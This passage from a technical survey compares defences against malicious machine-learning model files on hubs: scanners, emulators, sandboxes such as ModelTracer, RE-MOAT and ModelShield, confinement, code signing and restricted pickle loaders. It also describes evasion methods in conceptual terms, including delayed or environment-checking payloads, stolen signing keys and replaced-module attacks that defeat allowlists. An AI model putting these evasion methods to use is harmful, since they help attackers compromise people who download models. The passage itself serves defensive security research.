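The rule also has to cover files that a scanner skips because it doesn't support their format. In the tests by Lan and colleagues, Fickling skipped 25 of the 145 groups for this reason. The rule can't help if a scanner looks in the wrong place and finishes without an error, as PickleScan did with pickles that had unusual extensions.

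### Rejecting malformed files

A hub could also reject any file that breaks the rules of its format, even if a scanner can read it. This would catch Zombie ZIPs and archives with contradictory names or wrong checksums.

Jana and Shmatikov opposed having antivirus scanners reject malformed files, because so many legitimate files are malformed. This should be less of a problem for model files, because a few libraries write most of them and a hub can ask the uploader to save a model again. An antivirus vendor can't ask that of a program's developer. But some ordinary models would still fail. JFrog's *PickleScan Bypass via ZIP file bad CRC* (2025) demonstrates the checksum flaw with a public text-analysis model from Jina AI that already had a wrong checksum.

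The relaxed parser that Sonatype recommended lets people keep using slightly damaged models, but its developers have to anticipate how the loader will treat each kind of damage. A strict check removes that need because no damaged file reaches the loader.

Software repositories offer a precedent. Alpha-Omega (2025) describes a series of ZIP and tar flaws in Python and its packaging tools, along with the responses from Python and the Python Package Index, the main site for sharing Python libraries. The index now rejects some kinds of ambiguous ZIP archive at upload. This affects few developers because standard tools produce valid archives.

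A strict check can't resolve every disagreement, because a format's rules may be ambiguous, as ZIP's are, and some loading paths use valid files that the scanner can't open.

### Attacks on the scanner itself

Supporting more formats requires more parsing code, and an attacker may be able to exploit mistakes in that code to take over the scanner. In February 2023 Cisco disclosed such a flaw, CVE-2023-20032, in ClamAV's parser for HFS+, a file system used on Apple computers. The parser failed to check the size of a memory buffer, so scanning a specially made file could overwrite nearby memory and possibly run the attacker's code, even if nobody opened the file.

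Model hubs are exposed to this kind of attack too, since Hugging Face runs ClamAV on its uploads. PickleScan and ModelScan are written in Python, which prevents most such memory errors. The attacks described above only made them stop or miss something. A scanner that reuses a loader's parser may also have the same security flaws as that parser.

Jana and Shmatikov suggested running the parser with fewer privileges than the rest of the application, so that an attacker who took it over could do little. A hub can do the same by scanning each upload in an isolated environment with no passwords, no network access and no way to alter other models. This makes scanning slower and more complicated, but a hub has enough time to do it.

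## Emulators, sandboxes and behavioural detection

A static scanner can miss harmful instructions if an attacker encrypts them or puts them where the scanner doesn't check. Running the file avoids this problem, because malware has to decrypt its instructions and carry them out to do any harm. But this reveals only what the malware does during the test.

### Letting the virus decrypt itself

By 1997 several antivirus companies were using a method called generic decryption against polymorphic viruses, whose decryption routine differs in every copy. Nachenberg describes a scanner with three parts: an emulator, which simulates a processor and its memory, an ordinary signature scanner, and a control module that limits how long each program runs. They work together as follows:

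1. Load the suspect program into the simulated computer, where it can't damage the real one.
2. Run the program from its entry point. In an infected program, the first instructions usually belong to the virus's decryption routine or lead to it.
3. Record which parts of the simulated memory the program changes.
4. At regular intervals, search the changed parts for signatures of known viruses.
5. If a signature matches, report the virus. Otherwise carry on until the control module ends the run.

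The complexity of the encryption doesn't matter, because the virus does all the decrypting. The decrypted body is the same in every copy, so one signature identifies the virus exactly. Analysts could add a new polymorphic virus to the scanner in minutes or hours, whereas writing a special detection program for each one had taken days or months.

Symantec's *Understanding and Managing Polymorphic Viruses*, a white paper by Nachenberg from about the same time, lists the method's assumptions: the virus encrypts its body, must decrypt it before doing anything else, and takes control as soon as the infected program starts. The scanner also needs the decrypted body to stay the same, so metamorphic viruses, which rewrite their bodies, were a separate problem.

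### When to stop

The test of an infected program ends when the scanner finds a match. Most programs are clean and never produce one, so the control module has to end nearly every run without knowing what the program would have done next. Nachenberg estimated that five minutes per program would be enough to catch almost all polymorphic viruses, but no user would wait that long. Stopping after 15 instructions would be fast, but a virus could evade the scanner by starting with a few junk instructions.

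Nachenberg compared the difficulty of predicting whether a program will ever decrypt a virus to the halting problem. Alan Turing had proved that no program can always determine whether another program will finish or run forever. In 1997, every antivirus product had its own way of guessing whether a program would decrypt a virus.

In an example from Symantec, the scanner starts by guessing that there is a 10% chance the program is infected, adjusts this estimate as the program runs, and stops when the estimate is no longer above zero.

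| What the program does | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Overwrites a stored value without having used it | +1.2 |
| Runs an instruction that has no effect | +0.5 |
| Runs 100 instructions without writing to memory | −5 |
| Calls the operating system, DOS | −15 |

A decryption routine writes to memory constantly, and a polymorphic one also contains junk instructions whose results are never used. Ordinary programs soon call DOS. Under these rules, a program that calls DOS straight away drops to −5 and the test ends. A program that only calculates and shows none of the suspicious signs reaches zero after 200 instructions.

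Such rules needed constant adjustment. Symantec warns that changing rules tuned for 500 viruses to catch five new ones might cause the scanner to miss ten of the old ones. The rules also treat a call to DOS as a sign that a program is clean, but a virus might make such a call while decrypting itself. As virus writers made their routines look more like ordinary programs, the scanner would have to spend longer testing almost every program.

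Symantec's own product, Striker, replaced the general rules with a profile of each known polymorphic virus or mutation engine, drawing on nearly 500 characteristics. Suppose virus 1 shows behaviours A, B and C, virus 2 shows A, B and D, and virus 3 shows B, D and E. If a program does A, the scanner can rule out virus 3. If it then does D, only virus 2 remains. The test ends once the program's behaviour has ruled out every profile. Analysts could add a profile without affecting the others, but the method offered little protection against a new engine, because the scanner would soon rule out every known virus and stop.

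### Viruses that outwait the test

Some viruses could avoid generic decryption. Symantec imagined a virus that decrypts itself only half the time, and another that infects a program waiting for a particular key and takes control after the user presses it. Nobody presses keys in an emulator, so the second virus would never start there. Nachenberg described a third virus, whose decryption routine uses instructions that work on an older processor but not on the one the emulator simulates. Emulating every program on 20 types of processor would catch it, but would make the scanner too slow to use.

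Running a program several times would help against a virus that decrypts itself at random, but not against one that waits for a condition the emulator never meets. A few viruses already resisted generic decryption when Symantec's paper appeared, and analysts had to go back to writing special detection programs for them.

Nachenberg still considered generic decryption the most cost-effective method available, because most polymorphic viruses did not use such tricks.

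### From signatures to behaviour

Generic decryption reveals the virus's body, but the scanner still needs a signature to recognise it. Behavioural detection looks at what the program does instead of matching a signature. A program must make a system call, which is a request to the operating system, to open a file, connect to another computer or start another program. A sandbox can record these calls, and they are much harder to disguise than the code that makes them. A reverse shell, for example, has to connect to the attacker's computer, however the attacker has encrypted or encoded its code.

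The same kind of monitoring can run on the user's own machine while programs are in normal use. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two approaches. A monitor can look for behaviour that matches known attacks, but it will miss new ones. It can instead learn what is normal and flag anything else, but this causes many false alarms if normal behaviour varies widely, as it does among ordinary programs. For example, a text editor should not write to the system's list of user accounts, but a program for managing accounts has to.

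Malware that waits for a certain date, processor or key press may stay inactive in a sandbox, but it will find its trigger on the user's machine, because that is the machine it was written to attack. A monitor there can observe the malware's behaviour, but it has to intervene before the damage happens.

### ModelTracer

Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, applied behavioural detection to model files. Their program, ModelTracer, works in four steps:

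1. Start recording just before the model loads, inside a container that separates it from the rest of the computer.
2. Record the Python functions that run, and also the system calls, because Python's own tracing can't see into library code written in other languages.
3. Stop recording when loading finishes.
4. Flag the file if the record includes a network connection, the start of another program, a change to file permissions, or Python's functions for running text as code.

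The researchers tested 12,973 models from Hugging Face with ModelTracer, which flagged 86. They examined each of these by hand and found that 14 were malicious. Nine of the 14 opened a reverse shell, using the same code with different addresses. Three opened a web browser and printed a message, one listed the files in a folder, and one printed "pwnd!", so some of the uploaders were probably just experimenting.

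The other 72 alarms were false. They were triggered by models that opened a network socket, the endpoint of a connection, only on the local machine and closed it immediately. The researchers also examined a random sample of 383 models and found no malicious ones that ModelTracer had missed. Because malicious models are rare, this is only weak evidence that it missed none elsewhere. ModelTracer could have passed up to about 100 malicious models without any appearing in the sample.

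Pradhan and colleagues tested ModelTracer on the 3,000 malicious files they had made with new techniques. It caught 2,681 and raised no false alarms on 3,000 harmless models, the best combined result of the five tools tested. ModelTracer could catch a payload that eventually made a forbidden call without recognising the functions involved, which a scanner that checks imports must do.

Some payloads make no forbidden system calls. One that ModelTracer missed reads a file of user accounts and prints it, which requires only the calls for reading and writing. ModelTracer can't forbid these, because every model needs them to load. The researchers gave each file a random payload from a set of 20, so the 89% detection rate depends partly on how many payloads in the set made a forbidden call.

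Results on other collections vary a good deal:

| Malicious files | Caught by ModelTracer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 made with new techniques (Pradhan and colleagues) | 2,681 | 89% |
| 57 gadget files (Pradhan and colleagues) | 45 | 79% |
| 85 found on Hugging Face (Pradhan and colleagues) | 63 | 74% |
| 40 ordinary models with gadget payloads added (Pradhan and colleagues) | 16 | 40% |
| 84 in the PickleBall collection (Kellas and colleagues) | 44 | 52% |
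| 59 from the same collection that could do harm (Digregorio and colleagues) | 42 | 71% |

In their test of ModelTracer, Kellas and colleagues found no false alarms among 252 harmless models. They attribute the 40 misses to ModelTracer's short list of forbidden calls, which is in effect a blocklist of behaviour. Such a list can be just as incomplete as a blocklist of function names, but it is far harder to evade, because there are many ways to write a reverse shell in Python and few ways to connect to another computer.

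### What loading a model should involve

Digregorio and colleagues argue that an allowlist of behaviour is practical for models, though not for ordinary programs. PyTorch models are variations on what PyTorch can do, and PyTorch loads them in much the same way, whereas two text editors are different programs and may reasonably use different files. If almost every model behaves alike during loading, anything unusual is a strong sign of an attack.

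The RE-MOAT tool has a separate list of permitted actions for each combination of machine-learning library and phase of use, such as loading a Keras model or running a PyTorch one. An action includes its target, so reading the model file and reading the list of user accounts count as different actions. This distinction closes the gap that let the file-printing payload evade ModelTracer.

The researchers drew up the lists by running 600 harmless models they had generated themselves and about 1,000 from Hugging Face. An analyst checked every new action to make sure an attacker couldn't misuse it, which took between ten minutes and three hours. The five lists are short, with between 4 and 21 entries each and 27 different entries in all. The researchers estimate that an experienced analyst could add another library in one or two working days.

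They then used RE-MOAT to load 77,974 model files from Hugging Face. It flagged 23, all of them malicious. This is strong evidence that loading is as predictable as they argue. Casey and colleagues had found 72 false alarms in a sample a sixth of the size, using a method that relied less on the purpose of each call.

The result may be somewhat better than RE-MOAT would achieve in practice. The researchers left out 10,815 files because they needed extra software libraries, and models with unusual requirements are the most likely to behave unusually. They also checked only the files that RE-MOAT flagged, so the number of malicious files it missed is unknown.

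RE-MOAT detected all 31 demonstration attacks on PyTorch, Keras and TensorFlow, including four that used a Keras flaw that was not yet public. The researchers had found this flaw because RE-MOAT reported suspicious behaviour in harmless models. RE-MOAT missed 21 of 80 files labelled malicious in the PickleBall collection. The researchers reclassified all 21 as harmless because 18 only printed a message or did something similar, and the other three failed or stopped before doing any damage.

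Whether these count as misses depends on the purpose of the test. A file that prints a message does not harm the person who loads it, but it shows that the uploader has put code into a model, and the next version could contain a real payload. A hub has good reason to remove such a file, and a static scanner can detect it easily.

### Separating the model from its surroundings

Ali and Case (2026) present a third tool, ModelShield, in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*. Loading a model can produce thousands of system calls, many of them from the library or from the software that controls the graphics processor. ModelShield labels each call with the operation that caused it and carries the label over to any other programs the model starts.

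It then compares the labelled calls with 195 patterns of malicious behaviour. Most patterns require several related steps. For example, a model that reads a private key triggers an alarm only if it also connects to an outside computer and sends roughly as much data as it read, allowing for common encodings that make data longer. This prevents a false alarm when a model reads one file and separately downloads another.

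ModelShield raised no false alarms on the 252 harmless models in the PickleBall collection, but it missed 37 of the 84 malicious ones, for the reasons shown in the table.

| Reason for the miss | Files |
|---|---|
| The payload ran but did nothing harmful, such as printing a message | 23 |
| The payload needed software that the sandbox lacked | 5 |
| The payload worked only on Windows | 4 |
| The payload was broken or incomplete | 4 |
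| The file contained no malicious payload and had the wrong label | 1 |

Four of the 23 files in the first row wrote a small file to an unimportant location. RE-MOAT caught these because its allowlist excludes unexpected file writes, whether or not they match a known attack. ModelShield's patterns form a detailed blocklist that somebody has to keep adding to. Ali and Case had the language model GPT-5.5 review 10,000 models that ModelShield had passed. GPT-5.5 found one that ran an unexpected command, and they added a pattern for it.

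In another test, ModelShield also detected all 29 disguised attacks, which included gadgets, compressed pickles and old archive formats. None of the four static scanners in the comparison detected them all. Ali and Case used a payload that accesses a private key in 25 of the 29 attacks, so the test shows that ModelShield can detect disguised attacks but provides less evidence about the range of payloads it can recognise.

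### Payloads that do nothing during the test

In spring 2026 Ali and Case used ModelShield to scan 145,000 recently uploaded models from Hugging Face, ModelScope and Kaggle. They found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. Nineteen of these did nothing harmful during loading and acted only when someone used the model. ModelTracer would have missed them because it stops recording when loading ends. ModelShield found them because it also gives each model made-up input, such as a random image or a short text, and monitors what happens.

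The problem of when to stop therefore doesn't apply to loading a model, which ends when the loader returns the finished model, but it does apply to using one, which has no natural end. A payload could wait for the thousandth question or for a date next year, and no sandbox can run every model for that long.

A payload may also run only on certain machines. The Windows-only files in the PickleBall collection did nothing in ModelShield's sandbox, which runs Linux. The five files that needed extra software were all detected once Ali and Case had installed it, but a hub can't install every package a user might have. Whoever wrote these files probably wasn't trying to evade a sandbox, but the files still passed.

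Pradhan and colleagues tested deliberate evasion with three files for each method. ModelTracer caught all three files with a delayed payload, but only one of the three that first checked whether they were running on a virtual machine, a simulated computer often used for sandboxes. It caught two of three files with an ordinary payload, only one more than with the virtual-machine check, so the test doesn't establish that the check helps a file evade detection. It also doesn't establish how well a long delay would work, because a tool that records until loading ends can still catch a payload that runs after a short pause during loading.

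As of June 2026, Digregorio and colleagues knew of no model file outside research that was designed to evade this kind of analysis. Attackers have had little need for such files, since the scanners on the main hubs mostly don't run the models they check. If hubs began to run every model, attackers would have a reason to copy evasion methods from ordinary malware, and RE-MOAT has no special defence against those methods.

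The Mir2k trojan would have been hard to catch in a sandbox even after its attacker had activated it because, like the virus that waits for a key press, it relied on a person being present, and there is no one in a sandbox.

Waiting can make an attack that uses a pickle easier for a static scanner to detect, however. Pickle opcodes have no conditional branches, so the attacker has to put a condition such as "if today is the first of May" in Python code and call a function to run it. A static scanner may recognise that function. A harmless model also rarely needs to check the date. Static and behavioural tests can therefore each catch some attacks that the other misses. When Ali and Case ran four static scanners on 10,000 of the models, the scanners flagged 565, of which eight were malicious. ModelShield had caught five of the eight. Two of the others crashed before their payloads could run,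 and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing more with it. The other 557 alarms were false, so anyone using the static scanners alone would have had to check many harmless models by hand.

### Running every model on a hub

ModelShield takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model, not counting the download, and finishes 90% of models within 35.5 seconds. PickleScan's median is 0.07 seconds. Ali and Case calculate that one copy of ModelShield, on a virtual machine with four processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory, can test about 4,856 models a day. At that rate, scanning the 3.27 million public repositories that Hugging Face had in November 2026 would take one copy 674 days, or 100 copies about a week. Repositories with several models would take longer, and the total time would fall if Hugging Face skipped formats that can't contain instructions.

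This seems affordable for a large company, but it leaves out the largest files. ModelShield accepts files of up to 5 gigabytes, or about 2.5 billion weights at the common two bytes each. RE-MOAT's large test was limited to 16 gibibytes (about 17 gigabytes) and covered only loading. Attackers could easily avoid the sandbox if a hub let bigger files through untested, so the hub would have to use larger machines or refuse such files in formats that can run code.

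Whether a hub tests files before publishing them matters more than how fast it tests them. One malicious model that ModelShield found had been on Hugging Face for three days and had 108 downloads. It was presented as a language model that should have taken up about 300 megabytes, but the file was 10.2 kilobytes and contained a reverse shell. Ali and Case kept ModelShield running until August and found another 105 malicious models among 224,164. ModelShield detected one of them within an hour of the upload, but that model already had 126 downloads. Holding new files until testing finishes would usually delay them by less than a minute.

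Antivirus products never had this option with most programs, because the user was waiting. A hub can also retest a suspicious file with different operating systems, dates and software. A model that behaves differently in two of these tests deserves a closer look, even if neither test reveals a known attack.

### Confinement on the user's machine

Confinement limits what a payload can do even if nobody has detected it, whereas a test at the hub is useful only if it detects the payload. The user loads and runs the model in a process that can read the model file but has no access to passwords, personal files or the network. A reverse shell then can't connect to the attacker's computer. Delaying the payload until a later date doesn't avoid the restrictions, because they apply whenever the model runs.

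Blocking network access would have stopped most of the malicious models that Casey and colleagues found. Ali and Case describe a more ambitious attack, in which a fake Llama model collected passwords and keys from the user's command history, then opened a reverse shell. In a confined process, it could not have read that history or sent it anywhere.

Confinement, like an allowlist of behaviour, suits models better than most software because a model needs only its weights, its input, some memory and usually a graphics processor. A web browser, by contrast, is useless without a network connection. The program that uses the model may well need the network, for example to answer customers, but it can run separately and exchange only inputs and outputs with the confined process.

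RE-MOAT's lists of permitted actions could also serve this purpose. RE-MOAT checks each system call the model makes before the operating system carries it out. It only records violations, but Digregorio and colleagues suggest that a similar tool could stop the model instead. They haven't tested this on users' machines, and their method of intercepting calls would be too slow for constant use. A faster method might add little delay while the model is answering questions, since most of that time goes to calculations that make no system calls.

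A confined payload can still read whatever the user gives the model and alter the model's answers. It might also escape through a flaw in the operating system or the graphics processor's software. Some models download more files while loading and would fail without a network connection, so the user would have to fetch those files beforehand.

The larger difficulty is getting people to use confinement. A hub can test a file once for everyone who downloads it, but each user or company has to set up confinement for itself, and many people load models on a computer that holds all their passwords. Those who do set it up may switch it off when a harmless model fails to load. Digregorio and colleagues expected users to switch off the safety settings built into PyTorch and Keras for the same reason, so they turned those settings off in their own tests.

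## Application allowlisting and restricted loading

Antivirus software lets a program run unless it detects a problem. An application allowlist reverses this rule, so a computer runs only the programs on the list. This can stop malware that no antivirus company has ever seen, because that malware isn't on the list. Restricted loaders apply the same rule to model files by letting a pickle import only certain functions.

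### Choosing what to permit

Allowlisting requires a way to recognise permitted programs. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares the options.

| Rule | What may run | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Path | Any program in a certain folder | Malware in that folder also runs, unless only administrators can change the folder |
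| File name | Any program with a certain name | Malware can use the name of a harmless program or replace it |
| File size | Any program of a certain length | An attacker can make malware the same length |
| Hash | One exact file | Every update changes the hash |
| Publisher | Any program that a certain company has signed | The company's old versions, with known flaws, also run |

One recommended approach is to combine signatures with hashes, although this takes a lot of work. When a program gets a security update, someone has to add the new hash to the allowlist, or the computer will refuse to run the updated program. Someone also has to remove the old hash, or an attacker can still use the version with the flaw. To save work, many products let administrators name trusted updaters, whose files join the list automatically. An organisation can create its first list by scanning a freshly installed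 computer. If it scans a computer that people have already used, any malware there may end up on the list.

Sedgewick and colleagues judge that allowlisting can be "significantly more effective" than antivirus software against unknown malware, but they give no measurements. They strongly recommend it for computers at high risk. They consider it generally impractical for home computers, because these have no central administrator to maintain the list, and even large organisations need dedicated staff.

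### Permitted programs that run other code

A permitted program may run instructions from files that are not on the list. An interpreter, for example, runs scripts written in a language such as Python. According to Sedgewick and colleagues, some allowlisting products can check individual scripts, but others can only permit or block every script in a language, usually by blocking its interpreter. If a company using one of these simpler products needs a single Python script, it has to permit the interpreter, which will then run an attacker's scripts too.

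A flaw in a permitted program can have the same effect. If a malicious document exploits a bug in a document reader to take control of it, the attacker's code runs inside a program that the allowlist has already approved. Most allowlisting products check files on disk and don't detect changes to a program in memory. Publisher rules that accept old versions are therefore a serious weakness, because those versions may still have such bugs.

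### Stolen and misused signing keys

Publisher rules depend on code signing, which works as follows on Windows:

1. The publisher creates a pair of matching keys, a private one to keep secret and a public one to share.
2. A certificate authority, a company that checks identities, issues a certificate linking the publisher's name to the public key.
3. The publisher computes the program's hash and signs it with the private key.
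4. The user's computer uses the public key to check that the signature matches the program, and checks that the certificate is genuine.

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed this exact file. An attacker who has the key can sign malware, and its signature will be as valid as those on the publisher's programs.

Bit9 sold allowlisting software, and its customers' computers trusted files that it had signed. KrebsOnSecurity's *Malware Found Matches Code Used Vs. Defense Contractors in 2012* (2013) reports that attackers broke into one of Bit9's web servers in July 2012. Around that time, an employee started a virtual machine containing an old signing certificate, which Bit9 had not used since January. The attackers signed malware with the certificate, including two files dated 13 and 25 July, and sent malware to three of Bit9's customers. Bit9 learned of the breach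 only on 29 January 2013, from an outsider, and later gave antivirus companies the hashes of 33 files.

Bit9 admitted that it had not installed its own product on some of its computers, according to an earlier article by KrebsOnSecurity (2013). Its chief technology officer said the attackers had targeted the company because they couldn't reach its customers directly. That would support allowlisting, but Bit9 offered no evidence that the attackers had tried to reach those customers directly.

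Signed malware extends beyond a few famous attacks. In *Certified Malware*, Kim, Kwon and Dumitras studied about a million signed malicious files in 2017, the oldest signed in 2003. They identified 72 certificates whose private keys attackers had probably stolen or misused, and 27 that certificate authorities had issued to people impersonating real companies. Eight publishers confirmed that attackers had abused their certificates, and five had not known. One malware family copied itself into programs on developers' computers before the developers signed those programs. From 180 such computers, it could reach 93,016 others.

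Attackers who can't steal a key can buy a certificate on the underground market. *Issued for Abuse* (Kozák, Gates and colleagues, 2018) investigated four leading vendors.

For *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 3.2 million signed malicious files. Over half were unwanted programs such as adware. Of the 1,330,838 that were clearly malware, 82% had invalid signatures, often copied from another program. An allowlist that checks signatures correctly would refuse these files, but some security products don't check them correctly. Kim and colleagues found that 34 antivirus products could stop detecting known malware once it had a copied signature.

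Another 17% of the malware, or 228,206 files, was signed with certificates from recognised authorities. These files would pass a rule that accepts any validly signed program. A rule that accepts only named publishers would refuse malware signed by a fake company, but would accept malware signed with a key stolen from a publisher on the list. It's unclear how common each case is, because Zhao and colleagues couldn't determine how attackers had obtained most of the 23,252 certificates from recognised authorities. Of the 602 they could explain, attackers had stolen the private key for 284, used someone else's identity for 193 and invented an identity for 125.

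Certificate authorities can revoke a certificate after abuse, but they often do so late or not at all. Zhao and colleagues found that authorities had revoked only 17.56% of the certificates in their collection. Some attackers also hold several certificates under the same or slightly different names, so they can use another if an authority revokes one.

When an authority revokes a certificate, programs signed before the official revocation date remain valid, because otherwise revocation would disable every program the publisher had released with that certificate. If the authority sets the date too late, malware signed before it also remains valid. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018), in *The Broken Shield*, found that authorities had made this mistake, and that some computers continued to trust revoked certificates because they had not received the revocation information. In the earlier study,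 an estimated 80% of abused certificates remained a threat for more than 5.6 years after attackers first signed malware with them.

### PyTorch's weights-only loading

An allowlist of programs does not protect against malicious pickles, because Python is the permitted program and the pickle is only a file it reads. The check has to happen inside the loader. Ohayon and colleagues reproduce a short example of a restricted loader that permits only five of Python's built-in names, including `set` and `complex`.

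In this design, the same program checks the imports and carries them out, which avoids the differences between scanners and loaders that let many malicious files through. It also blocks gadgets that nobody has yet recognised as dangerous.

PyTorch introduced weights-only loading in version 1.13 and has used it by default since version 2.6. The allowlist for this mode contains the functions and classes that PyTorch needs to rebuild ordinary models. PyTorch's developers maintain the list, so users don't need the dedicated staff that application allowlisting requires. Users can add to the list, but they have to judge for themselves what is safe. They can also turn the restrictions off with a single setting.

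The main drawback of weights-only loading is that it rejects some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues were able to examine 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular Hugging Face repositories that offered models only as pickles. In 219 of them, or 15.4%, at least one pickle used an import that weights-only loading forbids. People had downloaded these 219 repositories 79.6 million times in a month. But only 36 different forbidden imports appeared across the 219, so a modest extension of the allowlist might cover most of them if the functions proved safe.

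The share of models that people can't use may be lower than 15.4%. Ohayon and colleagues point out that the popular Transformers library automatically saves training settings in a pickle that uses the function `getattr`. Someone who only wants to run the model usually doesn't need this file. Kellas and colleagues counted a repository if any of its pickles used a forbidden import, so they may have counted some of the 219 only because of such a file.

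Refusal rates are very different in other samples. Weights-only loading refused 54 of the 3,000 popular text-generation models that Pradhan and colleagues tested, or 1.8%. It refused 95 of the 252 harmless models in the PickleBall collection, or 38%, and those 95 were all the models from four of the 16 libraries. The restriction doesn't affect most users, but users of certain libraries can't load any models with it.

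These libraries are a weak point because their developers have a strong reason to turn the restriction off. Flair, a text analysis library, turns it off in its own code, so its users lose the protection without changing any setting and may not know it. Sedgewick and colleagues warned about a similar problem with application allowlists, where users who can easily get around the restrictions do so to run software they want.

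### Fickling's allowlist

Trail of Bits added a broader allowlist for machine learning to Fickling in September 2025. A program can turn it on with one line of code, after which Fickling checks every import while a pickle loads. To get onto the list, a function or class must not be able to do any of the following:

- run code, in any form;
- read or change parts of other objects;
- import or fetch other Python objects;
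- load another pickle or similar data.

Trail of Bits examined the imports in 3,000 pickles from the most popular Hugging Face repositories and added the harmless ones to an allowlist. Most of the files used the same few imports, so the list could be short. An allowlist for ordinary software is harder to maintain because a company may need thousands of programs that change with every update.

In Trail of Bits' own test, Fickling caught all the malicious files and passed 99% of the harmless ones. The testers made the malicious files by adding payloads to harmless ones, so Fickling only had to detect an import that was not on its list. They don't say whether the harmless test files were different from the 3,000 they used to write the list. If the files were the same, the 99% is too optimistic.

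Fickling did much worse in the test by Pradhan and colleagues, flagging 94% of the harmless models, but they used a general function for analysing pickles instead of the loading check that Trail of Bits describes. When they added the imports that PyTorch permits to Fickling's list and ran it again, it still flagged 2,374 of the 3,000 models. Of these, 2,370 received only a milder warning from a separate check on how the pickle uses its data, and four received the more serious warning that an unlisted import causes. This supports Trail of Bits' claim that a short list of imports can cover most popular models.

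### PickleBall

A single allowlist covering every library has to be either long or inconvenient. Kellas and colleagues designed PickleBall to generate a separate list for each library. It analyzes the library's source code to determine which functions and classes a benign model from that library could need. The user has to specify which class of model the file should contain, such as flair's class for labelling words in a text.

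PickleBall keeps two lists, one of names that a pickle may import and another of functions that it may also call. It fills them as follows:

1. Put the model's class in a queue.
2. Take the next class from the queue.
3. Check whether the class names a special function for rebuilding its objects. If it does, add that function to both lists, and add the types of the function's inputs to the queue.
4. If it doesn't, add the class to the list of permitted imports. Add its subclasses (more specialised versions of it) and the types of all its parts to the queue.
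5. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty, examining each class only once.

In an example from Kellas and colleagues, a library has a `Model` class that contains a `Tensor`. To rebuild a `Tensor`, Python calls the function `read_weights_to_tensor` with a file name.

| Class examined | What PickleBall finds | Added to permitted imports | Added to permitted calls | Left in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
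| `Model` | It has no special function and contains a `Tensor` | `Model` | nothing | `Tensor` |
| `Tensor` | A special function rebuilds it from a file name | `read_weights_to_tensor` | `read_weights_to_tensor` | nothing |

The file name is ordinary text, which a pickle can store without importing anything, so the process ends there. A malicious pickle that tries to call a function for running system commands will fail, because that function is on neither list.

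The lists can be incomplete because Python programs can attach new parts to an object while running, and PickleBall can't always detect this from the source code. So when a pickle imports something that isn't on the list, PickleBall substitutes a harmless placeholder and continues. It stops with an error only if the pickle or the program later uses the placeholder. Many of the missed parts are training records that aren't needed to run the model. Of the 18 flair models, 12 loaded successfully even though they contained parts that PickleBall had missed.

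PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to write the lists for a library, and it has to repeat this only when the library changes. Using the lists added less than a millisecond to the loading time of a typical model.

The table shows how many harmless models each loader accepted. For PickleBall, a model counted as a success only if it produced the same output as when loaded normally.

| Library | Models | Weights-only loading | PickleBall |
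|---|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics (image recognition) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| flair (text analysis) | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (speech analysis) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 (image recognition) | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| MeloTTS (speech synthesis) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 11 others | 149 | 149 | 149 |
| Total | 252 | 157 (62%) | 201 (80%) |

Of the 51 models that PickleBall refused, 44 came from Ultralytics and YOLOv5. These models used inconsistent names for the same class, sometimes leaving out the first part, so PickleBall did not find the name on its list. Better name handling might allow many of them to load. The two MeloTTS models loaded correctly but tried to load another pickle while running, which PickleBall did not permit.

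Both loaders stopped all 84 malicious files in the collection. The test was fairly easy, because the files used functions that no benign model needs and nobody had designed them to defeat an allowlist. PickleBall's lists are much longer than most files require. For each library, it permitted between 767 and 1,816 imports and at least 61 calls, while the test models from any one library used at most 63 imports and 11 calls.

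An attacker might be able to combine permitted functions to do harm. Kellas and colleagues compare this to return-to-libc attacks, in which an attacker who can't add code to a program misuses the library functions it already has. They knew of no such attack on PickleBall or weights-only loading. They describe other researchers who tried to defeat restricted loaders in ordinary Python software with automated methods, but had to go back to inspecting the permitted functions by hand when the loaders were well built. Permitted programs on an application allowlist have a similar weakness, but a person can examine 61 functions much more thoroughly than they can examine the interpreters and document readers on an office computer.

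Ohayon and colleagues object that having to write a policy for every library makes PickleBall impractical. PickleBall's own test partly supports this objection, because Kellas and colleagues had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries before PickleBall could analyse it. They also reused PyTorch's allowlist for parts of PyTorch that were too complicated. They expect better analysis tools to remove most of this work. Library developers could also publish the allowlists with each new version, so users would not have to create their own.

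### Attacks that bring their own functions

Pradhan and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker supplies the function that a pickle calls, instead of looking for one that the victim already has. They devised three kinds of attack:

- In the package attack, the pickle calls a function from a little-known package on the Python Package Index. The victim has to install the package and turn off weights-only loading.
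- In the external-module attack, the function is in a Python file that accompanies the model. The victim has to download both files and turn off weights-only loading.
- In the replaced-module attack, the attacker's package replaces part of Python's standard library with an altered version. The pickle names a standard class that allowlists permit, but the altered class runs whatever text the pickle gives it. The victim has to install the package but can leave weights-only loading on.

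The researchers added each kind of attack to 1,000 popular text-generation models, which gave 3,000 malicious files. They kept a file only if it loaded without errors and its payload, such as a reverse shell, worked. They then ran five freely available tools on these files and on 3,000 harmless models.

| Tool | Package attack (1,000 files) | External module (1,000) | Replaced module (1,000) | Harmless models flagged (3,000) |
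|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,834 |
| Weights-only loading | 1,000 | 1,000 | 39 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | 907 | 953 | 821 | 0 |

The package and external-module attacks work only if the attacker persuades the victim to turn off weights-only loading, which rejected every file used in these attacks. This may not be difficult, since the instructions for some harmless models also require users to turn it off.

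Weights-only loading stopped only 39 of the 1,000 replaced-module files, because the instructions added to those 39 happened to act on a dictionary, which the loader does not allow at that point. After Pradhan and colleagues adjusted the files to avoid this, the loader stopped none of them. Fickling flagged all 1,000 files, but it flagged none after the researchers added PyTorch's permitted imports to its allowlist.

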